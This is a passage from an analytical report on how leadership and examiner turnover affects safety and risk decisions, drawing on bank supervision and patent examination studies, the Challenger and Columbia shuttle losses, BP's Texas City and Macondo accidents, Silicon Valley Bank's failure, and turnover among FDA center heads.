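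The economists also studied banks that moved from supervision by both supervisors at once to supervision by each in turn. These banks received better ratings, held slightly less equity and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the scheme. The economists interpret this as weaker supervision, since the stricter supervisor now examined the banks only every other time.

### The same bank, a different examiner

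State and federal supervisors belong to institutions with different budgets and loyalties, so the gap between them reveals little about how two people who hold the same job in turn would differ. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that situation by studying the individual examiners who lead bank inspections. It also uses rotation, and it compares examiners who worked in the same state and period. Within each state and period, which examiner a bank got appeared unrelated to the bank's health.

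Even so, the examiner affected the rating. In simulations, a healthy bank that would otherwise have received a rating of 2 had a 4.2 percent chance at each examination of receiving a 3 or worse purely because of who examined it. For comparison, 6.7 percent of banks with a 2 moved to a 3 for any reason. Another 5 percent of the banks that should have received a 2 received a 1, so they got less scrutiny than they needed. The two errors don't cancel out, because they affect different banks.

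When a tougher examiner rated a bank one point worse than its condition explained, the bank's capital ratio rose by 24 percent of the typical level within a year and its lending grew much more slowly. Both effects were still visible three years later, by which time other examiners had probably visited.

Much of the disagreement was pattern noise. Examiners based about half of the overall rating on their opinion of the bank's management, the most subjective component, and they also differed in how much weight they gave the others. The revised version of *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that examiners disagreed about these weights even when they agreed on every component. Two heads of safety at an AI lab could likewise reach opposite conclusions even if the lab's testers agreed on the result of every test.

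Some of this personal judgment was valuable. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners had rated it 2 on every component except management, which they rated 3, and gave it a 3 overall. Averaging the six components would have hidden that warning. Examiners' ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on banks' financial figures, though machine-learning models did better than the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks. Moderate limits on how heavily examiners could count the subjective components improved the predictions and reduced disagreement, but replacing discretion entirely with a simple formula would have lost useful knowledge.

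### New patent examiners and old ones

The raters in both bank studies differed from the start, but where someone draws a line can also depend on how long they have been in the job. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) followed nearly 10,000 applications filed with the US patent office in January 2001. Examiners make a threshold judgment when they decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, although an error usually causes financial loss rather than deaths. Most supervisors who described their practice to the researchers assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, so veterans and newcomers should have received similar ones.

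The patent office granted 72 percent of the applications. Within the same technical field, examiners with eight or more years of experience were 11 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than those in their first two years. When they granted one, they were 13 points more likely to do so without first raising an objection. They also cited nearly two fewer earlier patents per case, which suggests they searched less.

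Turnover can make an organization stricter. New patent examiners were stricter than veterans, so replacing a veteran with a recruit would have been expected to reduce approvals. More than 60 percent of the examiners who handled computer inventions had less than a year's experience, compared with under 20 percent in mechanics and chemistry, and the computer field had the lowest grant rate. Lemley and Sampat think that its many new examiners may explain part of this. If so, applicants in this fast-growing field faced stricter review partly because the office had been hiring.

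Veterans may have approved more applications because they used a looser criterion or because they were worse at telling good applications from bad. About 2,700 of the inventions had also gone to the European Patent Office, whose decisions provide a rough check. Of the inventions that office granted, new American examiners approved about 89 percent and veterans about 92 percent, a difference that could be chance. Of those it rejected, new examiners approved about 54 percent and veterans about 65 percent. If the European decisions were correct, the calculation used for Baker would give a gap of about 1.1 for new examiners and 1.0 for veterans. These gaps differ by well under the margin of error, so the figures fit a looser criterion better than a loss of skill. But the European decisions are a doubtful standard, as Lemley and Sampat point out, because critics accuse that office of laxity too.

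Factors other than memory may explain most of this. The office expected examiners to work faster as they rose in grade. In one field, a junior examiner had about 45 hours to earn two work credits and a more senior one about 32. Senior examiners could also sign off on their own decisions without review, and some may have fallen behind developments in their field. The data can't separate these explanations. Strict examiners don't seem to have been more likely to leave, since those who left within five years had granted patents at the same rate as comparable colleagues who stayed. But because all the applications date from a single month, the study can't show that any one examiner grew more lenient over time.

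It also can't establish who was right. Lemley and Sampat say that depends on whether the office grants too many patents or too few. An earlier study, *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* by Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, looked at whether the US appeals court for patent cases later found a patent invalid, and found that the examiner's experience made no detectable difference. But few patents reach that court, and refused applications can't be tested this way, so the result cannot show whether newcomers turned away inventions that deserved protection.

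### From examiners to successive leaders

Replacing a head of safety could have a smaller effect than replacing a bank examiner, because the same employer often chooses and trains both the outgoing and the incoming head, so the two may think more alike than two examiners assigned on a schedule. The effect could also be larger, because a head of safety may choose the tests, hire the testers and rewrite the policy, while an examiner applies a scale that someone else wrote and then moves on.

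Comparing an office's decisions under successive leaders gets closer to the question, but loses the advantage of rotation because the leaders are not assigned by a calendar. Patently-O's *The Third Way* (2026) plots the share of American patent applications that examiners allowed from 2005 to 2025, with shaded bands for the tenure of each confirmed director. It dates each decision by the examiner's last action rather than the later grant, so that the decision is counted under the director in office at the time. However, court rulings and the mix of inventions also changed over those twenty years, and presidents sometimes nominate directors because they want the office to become stricter or more generous. Similarly, if a company's board wants faster releases and appoints a more permissive head of safety to deliver them, the rise in approvals after the handover will reflect the board's earlier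 decision to loosen the threshold.

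## Did leadership turnover contribute to the accidents at NASA and BP?

Decision records can show that a safety threshold changed when a new leader took over, but they rarely show what that leader didn't know. Accident investigators can sometimes find this out by reading internal memos and questioning the people who made the decisions. The losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the blowout of BP's Macondo well are among the best-documented cases.

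Turnover contributed to an accident only if a new leader's predecessor knew or did something that the new leader did not, and that difference affected the decision. A recent appointment before a disaster doesn't prove this. In all four cases, some people in the organization had seen signs of danger. The questions are why their knowledge did not stop the activity and whether a change of personnel contributed to that failure.

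### Challenger's seals

On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup to the first.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), engineers discovered the weakness in 1977. In a pressure test, the two sides of a joint bent apart instead of together, which loosened the rings just when they needed to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two warning memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978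 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, a primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches, the worst damage to a primary ring ever found in this type of joint on a recovered booster. Nobody reported it to the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might fail once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but exceptional cases.

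In February 1984, another flight damaged two more rings. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of about 5 percent. NASA kept flying. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, with the joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, hot gas got past the primary rings in four joints and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol identified cold as a factor in an analysis that filled 18 pages at one level of review. At the top level, the analysis was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

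The April 1985 flight was worse. In a similar joint at the booster's nozzle, the primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the backup eroded too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's own definition, the constraint should have stopped launches until engineers fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not recur. Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights. He could impose and waive constraints himself, and no procedure required his superiors to review either decision.

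In December, Thiokol suggested that Marshall close the problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still working on a repair. When the Commission asked one of the engineers why he had requested the closure, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff wrongly marked the problem as closed.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, with freezing temperatures forecast overnight, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with Marshall. They recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight, because cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

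Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Witnesses told the Rogers Commission that during this time a senior vice president asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that a booster was ready, but that evening its engineers had tried and failed to prove that it would not work. The standard for launching had changed within a few hours without any change in personnel.

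The engineers' case also looked weaker than it was. Managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it counted damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below and on only three of the twenty at 66 or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison before the accident, so leadership turnover could not have caused them to lose it.

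### Who was new, and what they didn't know

Questions about a booster normally went up a chain of four managers.

| Post | Holder | Start | What the holder knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster project manager, Marshall | Lawrence Mulloy | November 1982 | Imposed and waived the constraint; argued against Thiokol's recommendation |
| Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Stanley Reinartz | August 1985 | Took part in the teleconference; decided not to report it further up |
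| Shuttle program manager, Houston | Arnold Aldrich | August 1985 | Knew of earlier ring damage, but not of the constraint, the waivers or the teleconference |
| Head of space flight, Washington | Jesse Moore | 1984 | Did not know of the constraint, the waivers or Thiokol's objection |

Two of the four had been in their jobs for about five months. In *Challenger*, an account written for a NASA history project, Aldrich (2008) suggested that one of these changes may have mattered. Reinartz had replaced Robert Lindstrom, who had been with the shuttle program since its early years. Lindstrom had always kept Houston informed about Marshall's work, and Houston had come to rely on him to do so. Aldrich realized afterwards that Reinartz had not taken on this role.

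On the night of the teleconference, Reinartz's deputy advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz did not. The launch director later testified that NASA would not have launched if he and his colleagues had known about the 53-degree recommendation. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to showing that turnover affected a decision. Reinartz did not continue his predecessor's unwritten habit, and the missing information would probably have stopped the launch.

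But there are good reasons to doubt this. Aldrich suggested it tentatively, 22 years later, and it places the breakdown at Marshall instead of in his own office. More importantly, Lindstrom was still in the job when Mulloy imposed the constraint in July 1985, and Houston apparently didn't hear about that either. Aldrich doesn't recall either of his predecessors knowing how worried the engineers were. Lindstrom may have been a better communicator than Reinartz, but he apparently hadn't gotten the O-ring concerns through to Houston.

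Houston also had a gap in leadership at a bad time, in the summer of 1985. An acting manager ran the program until Aldrich took over in a reorganization that NASA dated to August 12. A week later, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the full history of the O-ring damage and said it was safe to keep flying. The Commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Moore, for whom the briefing was intended, did not attend, and neither did anyone from Houston.

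A more established program manager might have heard about the briefing and insisted on attending. But Aldrich blames headquarters and Marshall for bypassing his office, and experience had not kept him fully informed before his promotion. He had managed the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carries the crew, through 15 launches without learning of a 1983 directive that ended the requirement to report most safety problems to the program office.

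Another apparent effect of turnover, the delay in reviewing the booster seals, looks weaker on inspection. In the spring of 1984, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review due by the end of May, but the answer took 15 months. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) relayed a New York Times report that the two officials who ordered the review, Hans Mark and James Abrahamson, had both resigned before it was finished. However, Michael Weeks, who signed the order, stayed at headquarters. In June 1985 a colleague reminded him in writing that Thiokol had still not answered, and in August he chaired the briefing where Thiokol gave its answer.

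A vacancy may have mattered more than any of these departures. Headquarters once had a program director between Moore's post and Aldrich's, but it had left the job empty for years because it preferred to run the shuttle from Houston. NASA filled the job again after the accident, when the Commission recommended stronger management at headquarters. It is impossible to know whether a director would have discovered the waivers, but the director's job would have been to follow the whole program from Washington.

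William Graham became acting administrator in December 1985 after only eight days at NASA. His predecessor, James Beggs, had led the agency since 1981 and told the Commission that he'd had no specific concerns about the joints. Beggs had not received the information despite his long tenure, so Graham's inexperience probably made little difference on this point.

Lower down, some of the people with the longest memories took part in the decision. Hardy had managed the booster project in 1979, when Marshall sent him a copy of the second warning memo, and he was on the teleconference seven years later. Marshall's director, William Lucas, had run the center since 1974. He heard on the evening of January 27 that Thiokol was worried, and the next morning that the matter was settled. He told neither Aldrich nor Moore because he was not part of their reporting chain.

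Marshall may have lost some knowledge when Mulloy took over. He testified that nobody expected the rings to erode at that time, although one had eroded on the shuttle's second flight a year earlier. Marshall had not logged that damage in its tracking system, so a newcomer who relied on the system would not have found it. By 1986, however, Mulloy had spent three years on the problem and knew its history as well as almost anyone in management.

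In its findings on the launch decision and the O-ring history, the Commission did not name turnover as a cause. It blamed NASA and Thiokol for accepting growing damage, Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally, and Thiokol's managers for overruling their engineers to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the case against the managers was that they knew or should have known of a hazard but failed to act on it promptly or tell senior officials about it.

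### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in a 1996 book on the launch decision. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, she concluded that because the risk had not yet caused a disaster, flights continued even while engineers were studying it. She called this the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan found that NASA and Thiokol repeatedly went through the same sequence. A test or flight produced a sign of danger that was not expected from the design. Officials formally acknowledged that the risk had increased, and engineers studied the evidence. They then found grounds for treating the risk as acceptable, sometimes with a small repair or a tighter check, and recorded that decision. The shuttle flew and returned safely. When the next sign of danger appeared, people compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather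 than with the original design, which allowed for no damage.

In 1981, any erosion of the O-rings was a surprise, but by 1984 erosion of up to 0.090 inches was within expectations. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers took comfort from tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Mulloy agreed with a member of the Rogers Commission who suggested that his criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased.

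Senior officials also heard less about the ring damage as it recurred. NASA's reviews concentrated on problems outside previous experience, so once the damage had become familiar, managers no longer had to present it as an anomaly. One attempt to fix the problem may have made it worse. To make sure the rings sealed, technicians raised the air pressure in a leak test before launch, although both NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through.

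Successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a faulty joint had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had about a 38 percent chance (0.96²⁴) of completing 24 flights without a loss. Its clean record was therefore compatible with a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette".

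Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the joint was acceptable, in an organization where cost and schedule pressures had become part of ordinary engineering judgment. She disagreed that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, replacing Mulloy with someone else from the same organization might have changed little.

Her account also counts against blaming the accident simply on turnover, because normalization depends on memory. Engineers and managers can use the last flight's survival of 0.053 inches of erosion as a precedent only if they remember it. The group at Marshall and Thiokol remembered its past approvals very well but drew the wrong lesson from them. A complete change of staff might have broken the pattern, since a newcomer could have asked why anyone was flying with burned seals. But it might equally have strengthened the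 pattern, if the newcomers had learned that the erosion was "acceptable" without learning about the doubts behind that judgment.

How long people had worked on the boosters did not predict which side they took. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager with nearly 25 years in solid rocket motors, thought the company should stop shipping them until it had fixed the seals. Allan McDonald, who kept arguing at the launch site for a delay while his superiors conferred, had been on the program for less than three years.

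### Columbia and the lessons of 1986

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas on reentry. Foam loss had a history roughly like that of the O-ring erosion before the Challenger accident. The shuttle's design rules did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, but foam had come off on most launches, and after many safe landings managers treated it as a maintenance problem.

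In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster. Managers asked for a study of the cause but did not classify the event as an anomaly that NASA had to resolve before flying again. They later postponed the study's deadline until after Columbia's mission. The strike happened only four months before the accident, so remembering it did not require a long institutional memory.

The main decision-makers were not newcomers either. Ron Dittemore had managed the shuttle program since 1999. Linda Ham had worked at NASA for about two decades and chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight day to day. During the mission she wrote in an email that the reasons for continuing to fly after the October strike had been poor. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but NASA never obtained them. The managers wanted proof that the damage was dangerous,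 which the engineers couldn't provide without the pictures. Thiokol's engineers had been in much the same position in 1986.

The Columbia accident board saw clear parallels with Challenger. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article, quotes the board's list of organizational causes. These include years of tight resources, changing priorities, schedule pressure, the lack of an agreed national vision, and treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle when it was still experimental. The list does not include leadership turnover.

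Gradual loss of memory may still have contributed. NASA had cut the shuttle workforce heavily during the 1990s and moved much of the work to contractors, which left fewer government engineers who could challenge a contractor's analysis. Even without those cuts or unusual turnover among leaders, ordinary staff turnover could have removed most of the people who lived through the first accident. If 10 percent of the staff left each year, only about 17 percent of them would still have been there for the second accident 17 years later.

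But the board's account fits normalization better than forgetting. Managers knew about the foam and could give reasons for flying with it, but the habit of distrusting such reasons had faded since 1986. That habit resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge, the shared sense of how far something may depart from the ideal, which an organization can lose even if its leaders stay.

### Texas City's warnings

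On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Many of the victims were in temporary trailers near the stack.

The site had a major change of leadership a few years earlier, when its owner, Amoco, merged with BP at the end of 1998. The people who set its budget and safety priorities changed together. The stack was an old design that had released flammable vapor before. Amoco and BP both had chances to replace it with a safer system that would burn off the vapor, but neither did. Because Amoco had also kept the stack, its continued use cannot be due only to what the new leaders forgot.

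Rapid turnover among site managers could also have made Texas City less safe. A manager who expects to move on in two years may postpone maintenance and leave before the equipment fails, and the next manager may not know what the last one postponed. To show that this happened, an investigator would have to match each decision to cut or delay work with the tenure of the person who made it.

In the last few years before the explosion, the problem seems to have been different. The manager who took over the site in 2002 saw the danger and reported it, but the organization did not act in time. He commissioned studies of the site's condition, which described run-down equipment and, in early 2005, a workforce that feared a catastrophe. He also told senior executives that the refinery was not a safe place to work.

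Claims Journal (2007) reports that Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, made a similar criticism of BP's leadership. She said that executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the findings of process safety audits and other warnings about risk. Only the first of these failures could be a loss of information. Merritt added that BP's risk assessments had concentrated on personal safety (preventing injuries such as falls) at the expense of process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases); a site with few falls can still be at high risk of an explosion.

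EHS Today's *BP*, a trade-press account of the company's own final report, reports that communication between levels of management was poor and that the plant had neither an adequate early warning system nor an independent way to tell that standards were slipping. Without such a system or check, each new manager would have depended heavily on what the previous one chose to pass on. The refinery did not assess the risks of changes in staff and organization as carefully as it should have, so a change of manager could weaken safety without anyone having checked for that risk.

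The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP. That description is broad enough to cover frequent changes of manager, along with almost any other failure of management.

### Macondo's question of authority

The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on April 20, 2010, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men. The crew had just tested whether the well was properly sealed. The pressure readings indicated that it was not, but the people on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and went on removing the heavy drilling fluid that held back the oil and gas.

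The BP spill is the only one of the four cases in which investigators connected a recent change in management with the decisions before the accident. *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary by Bartlit's law firm, describes how a reorganization of BP's engineering staff in early 2010 delayed and distracted the Macondo team. Afterwards, the manager in charge of the well complained to his supervisor of chaos and asked, "What is my authority?"

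A risk owner who has to ask that question may not know whether he has the authority to stop the work. According to the summary, the reorganization "appears to have had an impact" on decisions in the weeks before the blowout. Nearly all the decisions that Bartlit's team thought had increased the risk came in those weeks.

The wording is cautious, and the change was a reorganization, not simply turnover. In a reorganization, people can keep their jobs and knowledge but lose track of who answers to whom. The manager who wrote the email knew the well's history, but he complained about authority. A handover is also supposed to settle authority, so the case suggests that a reorganization can cause some of the same harm as a change of leader, even if the leader stays.

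There was turnover on the rig as well. One of BP's two supervisors on board had arrived only days earlier, to cover for a colleague away on training, and had little time to get to know the crew or the well before helping to judge the pressure test. Yet the other supervisor had been there longer and accepted the same result. Both said the mistaken explanation for the result came from the rig contractor's drilling crew, some of whom had worked on the Deepwater Horizon for years. More experience of the rig might have helped the newcomer, or it might have made him readier to trust the crew.

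### Why accidents can't measure the effect of turnover

Recent appointments are easy to find before a disaster. Two of the four managers in Challenger's chain had been in post for less than six months, but this could be a coincidence. If each post changes hands every two years, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least two of four holders are in their first six months on any given day is about 26 percent. With four-year terms, it is about 8 percent. Both appointments came in August 1985, however, so they were probably not independent. An investigator who looks beyond these four posts will also find more newcomers.

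The O-ring memos stand out in hindsight, but a manager who had just taken over had to pick them out from many other concerns, assuming that anyone sent them to him. In the autumn of 1985, Aldrich was dealing with unresolved safety problems with a new upper stage that the shuttle was to carry and with exhaust ducts at a new launch site in California, while NASA was trying to raise the number of flights to 16 a year. Hindsight can also make a predecessor look wiser than he was, since nobody knows what Lindstrom would have done on the night of the teleconference.

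The accident investigations also lack a comparison group. Investigators study accidents, so they learn little about refineries that changed managers every year without a serious one. The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley researchers studied replaced their officers quickly and still operated reliably. NASA replaced almost all its top managers in the year around the Challenger accident, and its Houston center had four directors in 1986. The shuttle returned to flight safely in September 1988. By then NASA had redesigned the booster joints and Aldrich had approved more than 400 other safety changes, so we can't tell from that flight whether the new leaders made better decisions.

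A fairer test would follow many similar plants or rigs for years and record each manager's start date before anything went wrong. It would also have to count leaks and near misses, because disasters are too rare for a comparison.

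## What happened when banks and regulators changed their risk leaders?

Banks and public agencies usually publish when their leaders start and leave, so anyone who suspects that a departure led to a bad decision can at least check which came first.

### The missing risk officer at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology start-ups and their investors. It failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank had been without a chief risk officer for about eight months of the previous year. According to a company filing cited in Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023), Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left the company in October, and Kim Olson took over in December. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the collapse gives enough dates to test whether the vacancy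 caused the failure in risk management.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It measured this risk partly through the economic value of equity, the present value of everything a bank expects to receive minus that of everything it expects to pay. It limited how far this figure could fall if rates jumped. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017, about five years before Izurieta stopped work. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that managers had told the full board.

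In April 2022, the bank reduced the breach by changing its model instead of its investments. It changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. Deposits that stay for years at low interest become more valuable to a bank when market rates rise, and this gain offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

Suppose a much simpler bank has bonds worth $100 billion and deposits worth $92 billion, which leaves $8 billion of equity. If rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose about 4 percent of their value, or $4 billion. If the bank assumes that its deposits behave like two-year debt, their value falls by about 2 percent, or $1.84 billion, so equity drops by $2.16 billion, or 27 percent. If it assumes three years, equity drops by only $1.24 billion, or 15.5 percent. If the bank's limit is a 20 percent drop, changing the assumption from two years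 to three removes the breach, even though its bonds and deposits are the same.

The reviewers called Silicon Valley Bank's version of this change poorly supported. Many of its deposits were too new to have much history, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise. Most of the dates below come from *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review (SVBFG was the bank's parent company).

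| Date | Chief risk officer | Interest-rate risk |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | In post | The bank breaches its long-term limits on and off |
| January 2022 | In post | It tells supervisors that it may assume longer-lasting deposits |
| February 2022 | The chief executive signals a plan to replace her | |
| March 2022 | In post | The bank starts removing its hedges against rising rates |
| April 2022 | Stops doing the job | It adopts the new deposit assumption |
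| July 2022 | Vacant | It removes the remaining hedges |
| December 2022 | Successor starts | |

The bank proposed the new assumption and began removing its hedges while Izurieta was still in the job, so the vacancy can't explain why either change began. Her influence may have weakened once she was due to leave, but the review contains no sign that she opposed these decisions.

The bank did make some later decisions while it had no chief risk officer. It removed its last hedges in July. It also began to fail its own tests of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and managers switched to less cautious assumptions. At the time, a committee of senior risk officers was running the risk function. In August, supervisors wrote that many of these officers were new and "still completing baseline assessments". An experienced chief risk officer might have objected to the changes.

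By then, however, the bank already owned most of the bonds that ruined it. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank's securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. By the end of 2022, the bonds it meant to hold to maturity had lost $15.2 billion in market value, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion in capital.

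Keeping Izurieta might not have helped either. Supervisors and the bank had concluded that its chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank its size. The board, the managers and the chief risk officer had failed to see that a year-long program to improve risk management wasn't working. The bank's financial risk group also tended to collaborate with the business side instead of challenging it.

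Vacancies as long as Silicon Valley Bank's had occurred before. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Clifford Rossi, a former chief risk officer of a Citigroup lending division, recalled that his own post had been open for eight months before he took it in 2007. He still thought a gap in such a technical job could cause problems. The Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded only that the vacancy removed one layer of internal oversight. Supervisors could have cited the bank for breaking a rule that requires a qualified chief risk officer, but held off because it was looking for one. The vacancy did not cause the bank's dangerous position but probably made it harder to correct.

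### A new team of supervisors and an old rating

The bank's supervisors changed as well. In 2021, Silicon Valley Bank outgrew the Federal Reserve's supervisory group for regional banks, which have $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, and moved to the group for large banks. About eight people had supervised it, and the new team was to have 20. Unlike the alternating supervisors whom Agarwal and colleagues studied, this team took over because the bank had grown, so a change in the bank's ratings could reflect either the new examiners or changes at the bank.

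The regional team issued its last ratings of the bank in May 2021. On the CAMELS scale, where 1 is best, it gave the bank a 2 overall, a 2 for management and a 1 for liquidity, the ability to raise cash when customers want it. The large-bank team began examining liquidity in August. By November 2, it had reported six weaknesses, which its staff considered basic failings, not just a lack of readiness for the stricter large-bank rules.

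That autumn, the new team also considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. According to the Federal Reserve, officials decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, since their predecessors had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They postponed the ratings so the team could examine governance first. That examination led to three more serious findings in May 2022, and the bank's first downgrade since at least 2017 followed on August 17, about nine months after the team first considered it.

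In 2020, the old team had written that the bank's risk function was immature and lacked authority. Examiners had also noticed the breached interest-rate limits, but they raised the interest-rate problems in advisory comments or spoken remarks, not as formal findings that the bank had to fix. The old team's rating had more official weight than these doubts, so the new team had to gather evidence against it, and the organization's memory of the earlier judgment made that judgment slower to correct.

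UK rules require banks to arrange handovers between their senior managers, but the Federal Reserve had no established procedure for handing a bank over to its large-bank supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank was the first to make this move since stricter standards for large banks were introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. The inspector general found no evidence that large-bank examiners had joined any examination before the move, and part of the reason was that officials did not want to seem to be imposing the stricter standards early. The new team was not fully staffed until August 2022, when the bank's assets had reached $211 billion, up from about $161 billion at the time of the move. The Federal Reserve wrote an internal guide for such teams in December 2021, several months too late to help with this handover.

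Interest-rate risk received little attention during the change. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 that showed the bank was over its limits. In January 2022, the bank told supervisors about the deposit assumption it planned to use, and they recorded no concern. They postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first, and the bank failed before the examination took place.

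It is hard to tell how much of the delay the handover caused. Staff told the reviewers that in the years after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve canceled five examinations of Silicon Valley Bank during the pandemic, and the hours it spent supervising the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020. All of this would have affected supervision even if the team had never changed. The regional examiners had rated the bank satisfactory year after year, so they might have taken even longer to downgrade it. The large-bank team found serious weaknesses within months of starting, but hesitated to contradict its predecessors.

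Another explanation is that examiners already had considerable powers but needed to direct them at core financial risks, according to testimony on the website of the House Oversight Committee (2023), which compares the supervision of the bank to management consulting. The inspector general likewise found that large-bank examiners focused more on how a bank managed risk than on its financial results. If this is right, a smoother handover would have led examiners to reach findings about governance earlier, but they might still have missed the danger in the bonds.

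Much of this evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's review of its own work, although the inspector general separately concluded that the handover was ineffective. The Federal Reserve has since hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct a new review. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the first review was rushed and limited in scope. The new review is in dispute, and the inspector general was asked in a July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) to examine whether it broke any rules or wasted public money.

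### Eleven heads for two FDA centers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or rejects medicines. Its drug center reviews most of them, while its biologics center handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies. Staff scientists do the reviews, but a center's director can overrule them. Eleven people have led the two centers since January 2025.

| Center | Head | Time in post | How it ended |
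|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Patrizia Cavazzoni | Until January 2025 | Left the agency |
| Drugs | Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay (acting) | January to July 2025 | A permanent director took over |
| Drugs | George Tidmarsh | July to early November 2025 | Resigned after the agency put him on leave |
| Drugs | Richard Pazdur | November to December 2025 | Retired |
| Drugs | Tracy Beth Høeg (acting) | December 2025 to May 2026 | Fired, by her account |
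| Drugs | Michael Davis | Acting from May 2026, permanent from September 2026 | Still in post |
| Biologics | Peter Marks | Until April 2025 | Resigned under pressure |
| Biologics | Scott Steele (acting) | April to May 2025 | A permanent director took over |
| Biologics | Vinay Prasad | May 2025 to April 2026 | Returned to his university |
| Biologics | Katherine Szarama (acting) | May 2026 | Replaced within the month |
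| Biologics | Karim Mikhail | Acting from May 2026, permanent from September 2026 | Still in post |

Even this list is simplified. Prasad left for ten days in the summer of 2025, and Tidmarsh stood in for him, according to BioSpace's *FDA taps Szarama as acting CBER director as Prasad’s tumultuous tenure ends*. pharmaphorum's *FDA makes acting CDER, CBER chiefs permanent* counts Davis as the seventh head of the drug center since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, one more than the table shows.

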